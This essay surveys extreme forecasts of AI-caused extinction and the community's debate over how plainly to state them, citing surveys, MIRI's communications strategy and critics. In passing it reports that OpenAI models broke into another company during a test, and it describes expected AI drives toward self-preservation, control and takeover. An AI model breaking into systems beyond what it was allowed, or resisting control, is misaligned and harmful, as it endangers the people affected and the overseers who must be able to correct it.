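# Extreme forecasts in the AI safety community: how they should be held, publicised and kept apart from harassment and violence

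## What counts as an extreme forecast, and who makes them

An extreme forecast about artificial intelligence gives catastrophe a much higher probability, or a much earlier date, than most informed people would at the time. The best known come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who holds that a sufficiently advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Others in the field put the chance at one in two, or at one in ten within a decade. People in the field have disagreed for years about how to hold such views and whether to publish them. The argument grew sharper after an attack in April 2026 on the home of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman.

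Most of the forecasts at issue come from the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, forum writers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Much of their discussion is public and takes place on two websites. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009 as a forum about clear reasoning, became the field's main discussion board. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and whose donors have funded a good deal of safety research. The community also includes research institutes such as MIRI and the Center for AI Safety, campaign groups such as PauseAI, which wants governments to halt work on the most powerful systems, and the safety teams inside AI companies. Its members disagree about a great deal, but a researcher at Anthropic who helps to build the systems may well give the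 same probability of disaster as a PauseAI volunteer who wants them stopped.

They share a worry about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, which its makers might be unable to control. The broadest public expression of that worry is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety issued in May 2023. Many of the most notable scientists in AI signed it (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). It ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It gives no probability or date, so someone who thinks extinction is a remote possibility could sign it alongside someone who thinks it is nearly certain.

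### What p(doom) measures

People in the field summarise their views as p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Field gives the two ends of the range as 99%, from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, and effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. The numbers between those ends often aren't comparable, even though they look it.

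"Doom" covers several different events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction strictly, as no living members of *Homo sapiens*, and points out that a disaster that killed billions would not meet this definition. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's people but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity either dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Existential outcomes therefore include futures in which everyone is alive but AI systems, or a dictatorship nobody can remove, run the world. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a far lower threshold for "catastrophic", which could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. It reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to reach that threshold between 2025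 and 2030.

Unclear time frames cause as much trouble. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in the body, but its opening summary has "this decade", which shortens ten years to three or four. A "10%" quoted without a date could mean 10% per decade or 10% by 2100. If the danger were the same every year, which few people think it is, the first would compound to about 54% by 2100 (1 − 0.9^7.4), while the second would mean only about 1.4% per decade.

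A number may also hang on a condition. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets Hubinger's estimate beside two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% and gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years, provided that there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. To turn a conditional figure like his into an overall one takes two more judgements. Write *E* for extinction and *C* for the condition:

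P(*E*) = P(*C*) · P(*E* | *C*) + P(not *C*) · P(*E* | not *C*)

Suppose somebody agrees with Williams that the risk is 70% if neither governments nor companies act, but thinks there is a 50% chance that they will act and that the risk would then be 10%. Their overall estimate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. Both 70% and 40% are honest reports of the same opinion, and either could appear in a headline.

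Finally, forecasters distinguish an independent impression, which is based on the arguments alone, from an all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to what others believe. Someone who reaches 90% by their own reasoning might settle on 40% after noticing how many capable people disagree. Speakers rarely say which one they are giving.

### What the surveys find

The largest body of evidence on expert opinion is a survey series by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled published AI researchers four times since 2016. AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 respondents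 after removing those it had invited by mistake. Asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, and takes this as a sign that the field agrees on very little.

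The figures seem to show that about half of AI researchers (51%, pooling three versions of the question) would put the chance of doom at one in ten or more, not that AI researchers expect doom. Even this calls for some caution, because nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at these venues, are probably under-represented. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the previous round, the share who gave at least 10% varied between 38% and 51% depending on how the question was phrased. Giving a number when asked is also not the same as being worried. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

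The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks about narrower events with fixed dates. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 of superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, and a standing panel of AI experts. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast the technology moves. The median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if by then it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

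An earlier tournament by the same institute asked about extinction itself. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

| Who answered | Event | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |
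| AI experts, 2026, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% |
| AI experts, earlier tournament (Digital Watch) | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, earlier tournament (Digital Watch) | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

To find out why informed people disagree so widely, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 answers. Of those who gave their occupation, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. Respondents rated their familiarity with terms from machine learning and from AI safety. They then rated nine statements on a five-point scale, once before and once after reading a short, randomly assigned text.

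The ratings fell into two clusters. One camp sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other camp sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced systems. Still, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

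Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature, because the least worried respondents were also the least likely to know its vocabulary. In the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The evidence for this explanation is weak. Knowing the term correlated only weakly (−0.23) with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI read about it. The assigned readings hardly changed anyone's views. The group of safety researchers was also tiny, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. All nine averages Field gives for them are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered.

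In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, and much less in their values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what present systems can do, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether the world could recover from a failure. One podcast is a narrow sample, and what people argue in public may not be what persuaded them. Still, if the finding holds, an extreme forecast is mostly a claim about how the world works, which evidence could in principle support or undermine.

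### Extreme compared with whom, and when

Whether a forecast counts as extreme depends on the group it is compared with. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a public event on AI risk at Harvard had a median estimate of about 50% for extinction or severe disempowerment before the event. They had chosen to attend, so their estimates tell us little about other people's. Among the general public, 17% of 2,100 American adults said in mid-September 2026 that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, in a poll for the news outlet Politico that Kommersant's *Politico* (2026) reports. An estimate of 95% would be far outside the range of most AI researchers, but similar to the view of roughly one American in six.

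Whether a forecast counts as extreme depends partly on its date, because opinion changes. The median answer to AI Impacts' general question was 5% in 2023, so someone who said 10% then was at double the midpoint of the field. By the end of 2024, the midpoint had risen to 10%. Events since then have pushed the debate further in that direction. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, suggests that the preceding two months may be remembered as when the fears of the "doomers" entered public consciousness, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company during a test. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, said in the same month that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

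A forecast can be extreme in its probability or in its timing. Hubinger's "more than 10%" looks ordinary beside the AI Impacts median, but it was his probability of full extinction within ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a lesser catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. Hubinger's forecast is therefore extreme mainly in how soon he expects the danger. Yudkowsky's is extreme in its probability, because he is close to certain about the outcome but vague about the year.

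### How the best-known forecasts became public

Yudkowsky had warned about AI for two decades before most people heard of him, and his forecasting record over that time is disputed. He turned to open despair on 1 April 2022, in a LessWrong post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The date made the post ostensibly an April Fool's joke. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that the post called survival "unattainable" and said it was obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, which is how to steer the goals of AI systems well enough that they do not kill everyone.

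That post addressed people who already knew the arguments, but a year later Yudkowsky took the same forecast to a mass audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine that six months was far too little and that everyone on Earth would die if development continued as it was.

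The TIME article then set out what he thought would be enough. It called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as methods improve. Most of the later argument was about his response to a country outside the agreement that builds a cluster anyway. Other countries, he wrote, should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs. Under this proposal, states would use force to enforce an international agreement, and private individuals would have no role.

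The fullest statement is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone everywhere will die. They again propose an international treaty, this time to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and end all research that could lead to superintelligence. The book says little about when superintelligence might arrive. Yudkowsky has gone beyond this conditional claim in conversation, once telling the journalist Kevin Roose that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him. Kraus finds that confidence premature because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would actually defeat humanity, and what the world will have done before such a system exists. He also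 warns sceptics against declaring victory, since the same uncertainty means the risk could still be far too high.

### Belief, speech and action

People who call the TIME article irresponsible may be making any of three complaints. They may think Yudkowsky's forecast of near-certain extinction is mistaken. They may grant that he is entitled to his opinion but object to his discussing airstrikes in a popular magazine. Or they may accept both the forecast and its publication but reject the policy as too dangerous or unlikely to work.

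The first complaint concerns what a person may believe, which can be settled by looking at the arguments, the forecaster's record and the weight of contrary opinion. What a person may say in public depends on honesty and on how the words affect those who hear them, so a forecaster might be wrong to shout a well-founded estimate of 90%, yet right to report that estimate even if it is mistaken. A probability alone can't settle what a person may do, because that also depends on whether the act would reduce the danger and what is owed to the people it would harm.

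People who share a forecast act on it very differently. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former staff of the leading AI companies in 2026, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article from a Czech technology site, summarises the first twelve interviews. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high, and stays in his job because he believes his work directly lowers the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts, so the series can't show how common any view is.

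## The view that people should state their forecasts plainly

People often have to choose in ordinary meetings whether to state their forecasts plainly. Suppose a policy adviser who thinks there is a one in four chance that AI will kill everyone has twenty minutes with a senator. She can tell him that, or she can talk about AI helping terrorists to make bioweapons, which also worries her and will sound less strange. The argument for telling him her forecast is that he needs to know what worries her most when he weighs the danger. If she leaves it out, he will also struggle to see why she wants strict laws, because a problem that sounds manageable doesn't seem to justify halting an industry.

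MIRI's official policy is to speak plainly. Its 2024 communications strategy says that several people had advised it to be more diplomatic and not to lose credibility by seeming weird. MIRI declined for three reasons. First, many other organisations already take the pragmatic approach, and MIRI claims that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but soften the message in public. Second, it thinks audiences are tired of ordinary political talk and can tell when someone is manipulating them. Third, it wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, and it thinks only the full message could persuade anyone to do that. MIRI accepts that some people may stop inviting it for a while, and that it is probably making some mistakes.

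The last reason, which MIRI thinks is probably the most important, applies only to people who want something drastic. A campaigner who wants companies to publish their safety tests might well persuade a legislator who has never thought about extinction to require it.

### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares of MIRI makes the fullest argument for plain speech in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published a few months before his book with Yudkowsky. By courage he means saying plainly what you think the real problem is, which he distinguishes from rudeness. A speaker can tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree, offer to explain the reasons whenever the senator likes, and meanwhile work with him on goals they share.

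He starts from how listeners read social cues. A speaker who brings up extinction with an embarrassed laugh teaches them that believing in it is embarrassing, while one who treats it as an obvious and serious threat makes it easier to take seriously.

Soares next argues that speakers have more company than they think. Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers in the field all say there is a real problem, so nobody has to present it as a fringe concern. He suggests asking dismissive listeners what they know that those people don't. This works for the general concern, since a good part of the field agrees that AI might well cause extinction. It works much less well for Soares's own forecast that AI almost certainly will, which is far above what most researchers told AI Impacts. One commenter on the essay added that a speaker who cites authorities when asked to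 explain an idea can look evasive.

Soares also argues that diluted messages make people suspicious. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. By his summary, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had urged the drafters to say openly that AI threatens extinction. One of them, a friend of his, took the veto as a sign that the bill was already slightly too controversial, but Soares thinks it was too mild. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who spoke of regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He finds their reaction understandable, because people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports.

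He admits that the episode fits both readings, and it may fit his friend's better. In a comment on the essay, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, noted that AI companies and investors had lobbied against the bill, and asked who would have switched to supporting it because it was stronger. Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he had told the drafters his version was less likely to pass. He wanted it for its effect on the wider debate.

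In the same discussion, a PauseAI organiser gave more direct evidence against diluting the message. The organiser had once believed that people who joined for any reason would later come round to the extinction argument, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come round to the moral case. PauseAI got a Facebook group of about 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art to share its material, and nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright didn't attract much attention either. The organiser now thinks PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does. This account carries some weight because the organiser changed their mind after trying the other approach. But nobody tried the blunt message on the same group, which might have ignored that too.

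### What the dinner and the book endorsements show

Soares's best-known anecdote is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied with a bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and that this might start within three years. The guests had clearly misjudged their listener. But the official already held this view, so the story isn't evidence of whether plain speech persuades people who don't.

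His other evidence is that the book, which is as blunt as its title, won advance praise. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. Most of the people they reached through loose personal connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke, also endorsed it. Soares also reports that cold emails to celebrities got few replies and that most elected officials declined to comment, including some who had praised the book privately. Most people who work in AI, the readers best placed to judge the argument, declined too.

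The LessWrong moderator who featured the essay found this only moderately convincing, because MIRI had probably worked hard to collect strong quotations rather than a representative sample. The moderator wanted proper research on which kinds of rhetoric work with which audiences. Someone on the book's side replied that the endorsements would be surprising even if MIRI had picked only the best ones, because such praise is usually impossible to find.

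Both points are right, but they apply to different claims. A few selected successes are enough to refute the belief that no respectable person would put their name to such a book, and many advisers in Washington seem to have believed something like that. Soares's friend from SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what was politically sayable. But we can't infer from selected successes how often bluntness works. Even if the seven professionals were a random sample, five successes out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 95%. We also can't infer that bluntness works better than restraint, because nobody sent a milder book to similar readers. Experiments on how audiences react to confidence and alarm are better evidence on that question than anecdotes from dinner parties.

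The effect of plain speech may also depend on timing. Shlegeris thinks officials have become more receptive almost entirely because AI has become more capable, regardless of its critics' tone. Soares answers that congressional staff were already surprisingly open when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that blunt people deserve much of the credit for what has changed since. Another commenter, who co-wrote a report on AI mostly in 2023, remembered fierce resistance at the time to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what human minds can). By 2025, this person said, whole government offices took the subject seriously, and being honest no longer meant losing influence. Soares's friend similarly cautions that courage working in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023. If so, the tactical case for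 plain speech depends on the year, and anyone who wants a rule for all years has to argue that honesty matters in itself.

### How silence makes a view look rare

Two years earlier, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, argued on grounds of honesty that people should state their forecasts plainly. In *Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy* (2023), they say colleagues kept telling them that stopping progress towards AGI would be good but isn't feasible, and that asking for it would make others take their feasible proposals less seriously. These colleagues concluded that it was better to be tactical and say less, while avoiding outright lies. According to Leahy and Alfour, many people in the AI safety community privately think there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies unless progress stops, but they never tell politicians and journalists this. Instead,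 they express support for "responsible scaling policies", in which a company promises to match its safety measures to the power of its models. When Leahy and Alfour then ask for a halt, people tell them that most of the safety community disagrees.

Suppose half the people in a field hold an alarming view, but only one in ten of those says so in public. An outsider then hears the view from 5% of the field, and will think it ten times rarer than it is if they assume that everyone talks freely. Insiders can make the same mistake about one another, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. If they keep quiet because they think speaking up would look eccentric, the view will look rarer still.

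The silence can also end quickly. Suppose fifty advisers would each speak once ten other people had. All fifty would stay quiet after the ninth person spoke and speak up after the tenth. This is why Leahy and Alfour press prominent people especially. They imagine a large funder and a research group announcing that a sane world would stop, followed by the safety teams inside the companies and then the company heads who agree. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, one of the two says that people find the danger hard to admit mainly because nobody can be sure what the experts really think, and that each researcher who speaks frankly makes it easier for the next.

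The best evidence that some people do hold back is a long comment, posted under the 2023 essay, from someone who had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating grants. The commenter guessed that many of them feared an AI takeover more than bioweapons but talked about bioweapons because that danger was easier to defend. They also pressed newcomers to do the same, fearing that a clumsy meeting would discredit everyone's proposals. The commenter allowed that these people knew Washington far better and might be right that frankness would damage their credibility. But they can't widen the range of acceptable views if they all stay within it. Staying quiet may therefore be sensible for each adviser even though all of them would be better off if everyone spoke.

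The argument is weakest at *q*. Silence hides a view only if people hold it, and the campaigners may be wrong about what their colleagues think. One respondent to Leahy and Alfour said that many of the people the two criticise believe other policies could bring the risk below 10% without a pause, which would explain why those people say less than Leahy and Alfour do. Another was happy to say publicly that they would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for fifty years, but didn't see why everyone should have to announce it. A further comment was that people should say AI poses a catastrophic risk, but that a general pause imposed by governments would be bad policy.

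The surveys include people who might never volunteer an opinion. Many AI Impacts respondents gave doom at least a 10% chance. Any of them who keep quiet for fear of being alone are mistaken, and may well be so because others keep quiet too. But few researchers gave very high numbers even when asked, so near-certainty really is rare, rather than just rarely voiced.

In 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, accused Anthropic, and people around the large funder Open Philanthropy, of playing down the risks of AI for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, but only in answer to a question on stage. Bensinger points out that Amodei had spoken to lawmakers of the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks", even though Amodei expects very powerful AI soon. Bensinger asks what a member of the public would learn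 from the company's average statement, weighted by how prominently the company displays it. That is a fair test, and a company doesn't pass it by putting a frightening sentence deep in a long essay.

One of Bensinger's critics replied that Anthropic and Open Philanthropy don't think the situation is hopeless, so they don't call it that. Bensinger said he had never asked them to. But he has mistaken a milder opinion for complacency at least once. He read a short review of MIRI's book as saying that alignment was going well and that the leading companies were sensible. Shlegeris pointed out that the reviewer had called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important", and thought the reviewer would put that risk at perhaps 5% and consider it far too high. Bensinger thanked him for the correction. In the wider dispute, Bensinger also apologised for phrasing his criticism of effective altruists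 more harshly than he intended.

### Whether holding back is lying

Leahy and Alfour consider hiding a belief to be lying when it will predictably mislead people, whatever the motive. They add that people who do this to gain influence are lying for personal gain. Many readers who agreed with the rest of their essay objected to this.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that most people would call such silence misleading, or at worst a lie of omission, and that using the harsher word puts the other side on the defensive before the argument begins. It also isn't dishonest to campaign for a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of 20 dollars an hour can campaign for 15 because it might pass, as long as they don't deny wanting 20. Another reader, on LessWrong, gave the example of taking iron supplements once a week. Nobody would call it a lie not to mention this, even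 though almost everyone is left with a false belief.

*On Lies and Liars* replies by widening the definition of a lie to anything a person communicates that predictably leaves others more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. On this definition, people can lie by accident, and an honest member of a dishonest group can be a liar. That may be useful for deciding whom to trust, but calling someone a liar ordinarily also means accusing them of intending to deceive. The follow-up drops the requirement of intent but still argues that people should face consequences for lying, which is harsh on anyone who misled others by accident.

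The example of the iron supplements suggests a better rule, which is that leaving something out deceives people when they had good reason to expect to hear it. Strangers have no reason to expect a report on someone's diet. A senator who asks an expert about the dangers of AI expects to hear what the expert fears most, so the adviser who talks only about bioweapons may be deceiving the senator. An engineer who never mentions AI risk at parties isn't deceiving anyone, because the other guests have no reason to expect the subject to come up.

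The hardest case is a direct question. At a Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, asked Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, how great the risk from AGI was and how soon it might matter. Matheny said "I don't know", called the question really difficult, and then recommended audits and controls on computing power. One commenter, who believed he knew Matheny's views, thought the answer badly misrepresented them. Another was also disappointed but thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. It can be an honest answer to a question about probability, but the senator would have learned more from a rough range, or from hearing that Matheny couldn't rule out the worst, if that is what he believed.

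### Whether people really speak timidly

Shlegeris doubts that timidity is common. Soares had suggested in an essay that insiders speak to elected officials without the courage of their convictions because they get lost in the dispute over whether the risk is 25% or 90%. Shlegeris replied under the essay that he knew of nobody who did so for that reason, and that it mattered far more that so many people worried about AI work at AI companies. Someone else found the first claim very implausible and said that few people consistently speak with conviction when the stakes feel high. Soares said that in his experience most people don't do so with elected officials, and are often surprised when someone does and it goes well. He and Shlegeris were drawing on different meetings, so neither could check the other's account.

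Shlegeris also objects to the advice to present the danger as obvious, which he considers a mistake when listeners don't find it so. He says a speaker should distinguish between what the audience already accepts, what it disputes and what it has never considered. Otherwise listeners wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or takes them for idiots, and they lose the chance to say "that isn't obvious to me, why do you think so?" Shlegeris was criticised for making this mistake in one of his own talks. He now tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff".

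Soares accepted most of this and said he would never want anyone to pretend. He explained that he finds it obvious that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and that this is reckless whether the risk is 25% or 90%. His advice is much easier to defend in this form. But his essay told readers to act as if AI killing us all were an obvious, serious threat. A reader who followed that literally would sound surer than the evidence allows, and would misinform listeners who take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

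### Plain speech and overclaiming

Speaking plainly means saying what you believe and no more, so Soares judges his good and bad examples by who is speaking. "Even if you think the chance is very small, it's worth focusing on" is cowardly from someone who thinks the danger is substantial, but honest from someone who thinks it is small. "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" is courageous from Soares, but someone who puts the risk at 3% couldn't honestly say it, because heart disease is more likely to kill the listener. Soares even approves of AI developers who say that nobody should be racing to superintelligence and that they are doing it only because they expect to do it better than the next company, provided they mean it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, has made his own lists of acceptable and unacceptable phrases.

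So the norm lets people say "I think 90%" only if they think 90%. A campaigner who thinks 20% but says 90% to get attention breaks it, and so does an adviser who thinks 90% but speaks of "tail risks". As one commenter on Soares's essay said, a person can state with confidence that the risk is real and that society should be doing more about it, without claiming that everyone will die.

An honest speaker can still overclaim by leaving things out. If a forecast of 90% assumes that nobody slows down, the speaker should say so. Likewise, Soares says that if someone's estimate is low only because they expect humanity to come to its senses, they should make clear that humanity is currently on course for disaster. Speakers should also say whether a number is their independent impression or their all-things-considered view.

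Saying plainly what should be done is harder. Soares wants people to say "this is ridiculous and should stop", whatever their exact number. One commenter replied that someone at 25% can't always say this honestly, because some ways of stopping might make things worse. The commenter gave the example of leftists in Iran who said that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should stop. They were in a sense right, but their argument left out what might replace it. Another reader answered that people with this worry often end up telling outsiders that they would rather AI development continued, when they would actually stop it if they knew how to do so safely. The first commenter agreed that this is an easy mistake, admitted making it, and now tries to say "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this" more often.

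Stating a forecast plainly also doesn't make it correct. The first reader to comment on MIRI's communications strategy welcomed its straightforwardness and replied just as plainly that MIRI was wrong. The reader put the probability of doom this century below 20%, but understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80% unless there is a global pause. At most one of these estimates can be close to right, although both sides were candid.

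## The view that alarming forecasts should be publicised with restraint

Some people who want AI development slowed or stopped wish its critics sounded less certain. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI, thinks a 5% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe is more than enough reason to pause. She thinks that above that level, differences in the probability rarely change what anyone should do. A campaigner who insists that doom is nearly certain has to defend a much harder claim than arguing for a pause requires, and Elmore thinks many people take such a campaigner for a street preacher and stop listening.

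People can want restraint in publicising alarming estimates and still want strict laws on AI. Some also argue that forecasters lose trust when their predictions fail, or that few experts share the highest estimates. But most of their other arguments would hold even if those estimates were right.

### Losing allies over a number

The arithmetic supports Elmore's position. In a world of eight billion people, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance means 800 million. Anyone who accepts either figure already has good reason to support expensive precautions.

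Polls suggest that the public doesn't need near-certainty either. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) estimated that 51% of American adults would support a temporary pause. *Effective AI Outreach* quotes a US survey in which only 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. If the two samples are comparable, at least 29% of adults supported a pause without thinking extinction that likely. Some of them may have been worried about jobs or fake videos, so the polls don't show that a small risk of extinction persuaded them.

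The number does matter when a policy is itself dangerous. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of catastrophe from *p* to *p*′, but has its own chance *q* of causing something equally bad. It is worth adopting only if *p* − *p*′ is greater than *q*. If a treaty would remove the danger from AI completely but carried a 10% chance of an equally terrible war, it would make things worse according to someone who puts the AI risk at 5%, and much better according to someone who puts it at 95%. Elmore's threshold therefore works well for a pause that would sacrifice only money and time. It works less well for Yudkowsky's proposal, which would require nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange and is much easier to defend at 95% than at 5%.

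A campaigner who puts the risk from AI at 95% can still say so, and can add that someone who puts it at 5% has enough reason to support a pause.

Blunt claims also don't seem to repel everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people who heard Soares present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered a moderator's questions and objections for another 35, and then took audience questions. Of the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. The average estimate rose six points, to 57%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

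This is modest evidence for bluntness. Soares co-wrote the study, the audience had chosen to come, and nobody gave a milder talk to a similar audience for comparison. The average of 57% is also well below the near-certainty the book argues for, even though respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Most of the audience seems to have taken the danger seriously without accepting the book's thesis, which is roughly what Elmore would predict.

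### Extinction or everyday harms

Campaigners also disagree about whether the public should hear about extinction first. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that the field should ally with ordinary people who worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. A San Francisco protest against the AI race that March had drawn between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that rich tech workers talking about extinction won't bring hundreds of people onto the streets. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit about extinction risk, says openly that extinction is his main concern, but thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach that subject.

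Two message tests support them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a tech founder, summarises the second test, a randomised trial by the research group Social Change Lab. In March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scale is relative, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people would act.

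Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in campaigning and communications, offer three explanations. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. They also find it hard to engage with a danger that resembles nothing in their own lives. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did change opinion, but Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this was because millions of people at the time had lived through the Second World War and knew what a destroyed city looked like.

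Both tests compared topics, so they don't show whether "10%" works better than "95%". They also tested the general public, and other audiences may respond differently. According to the same essay, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. The essay also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 British and American participants, which suggest that reading about existential risk makes people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms.

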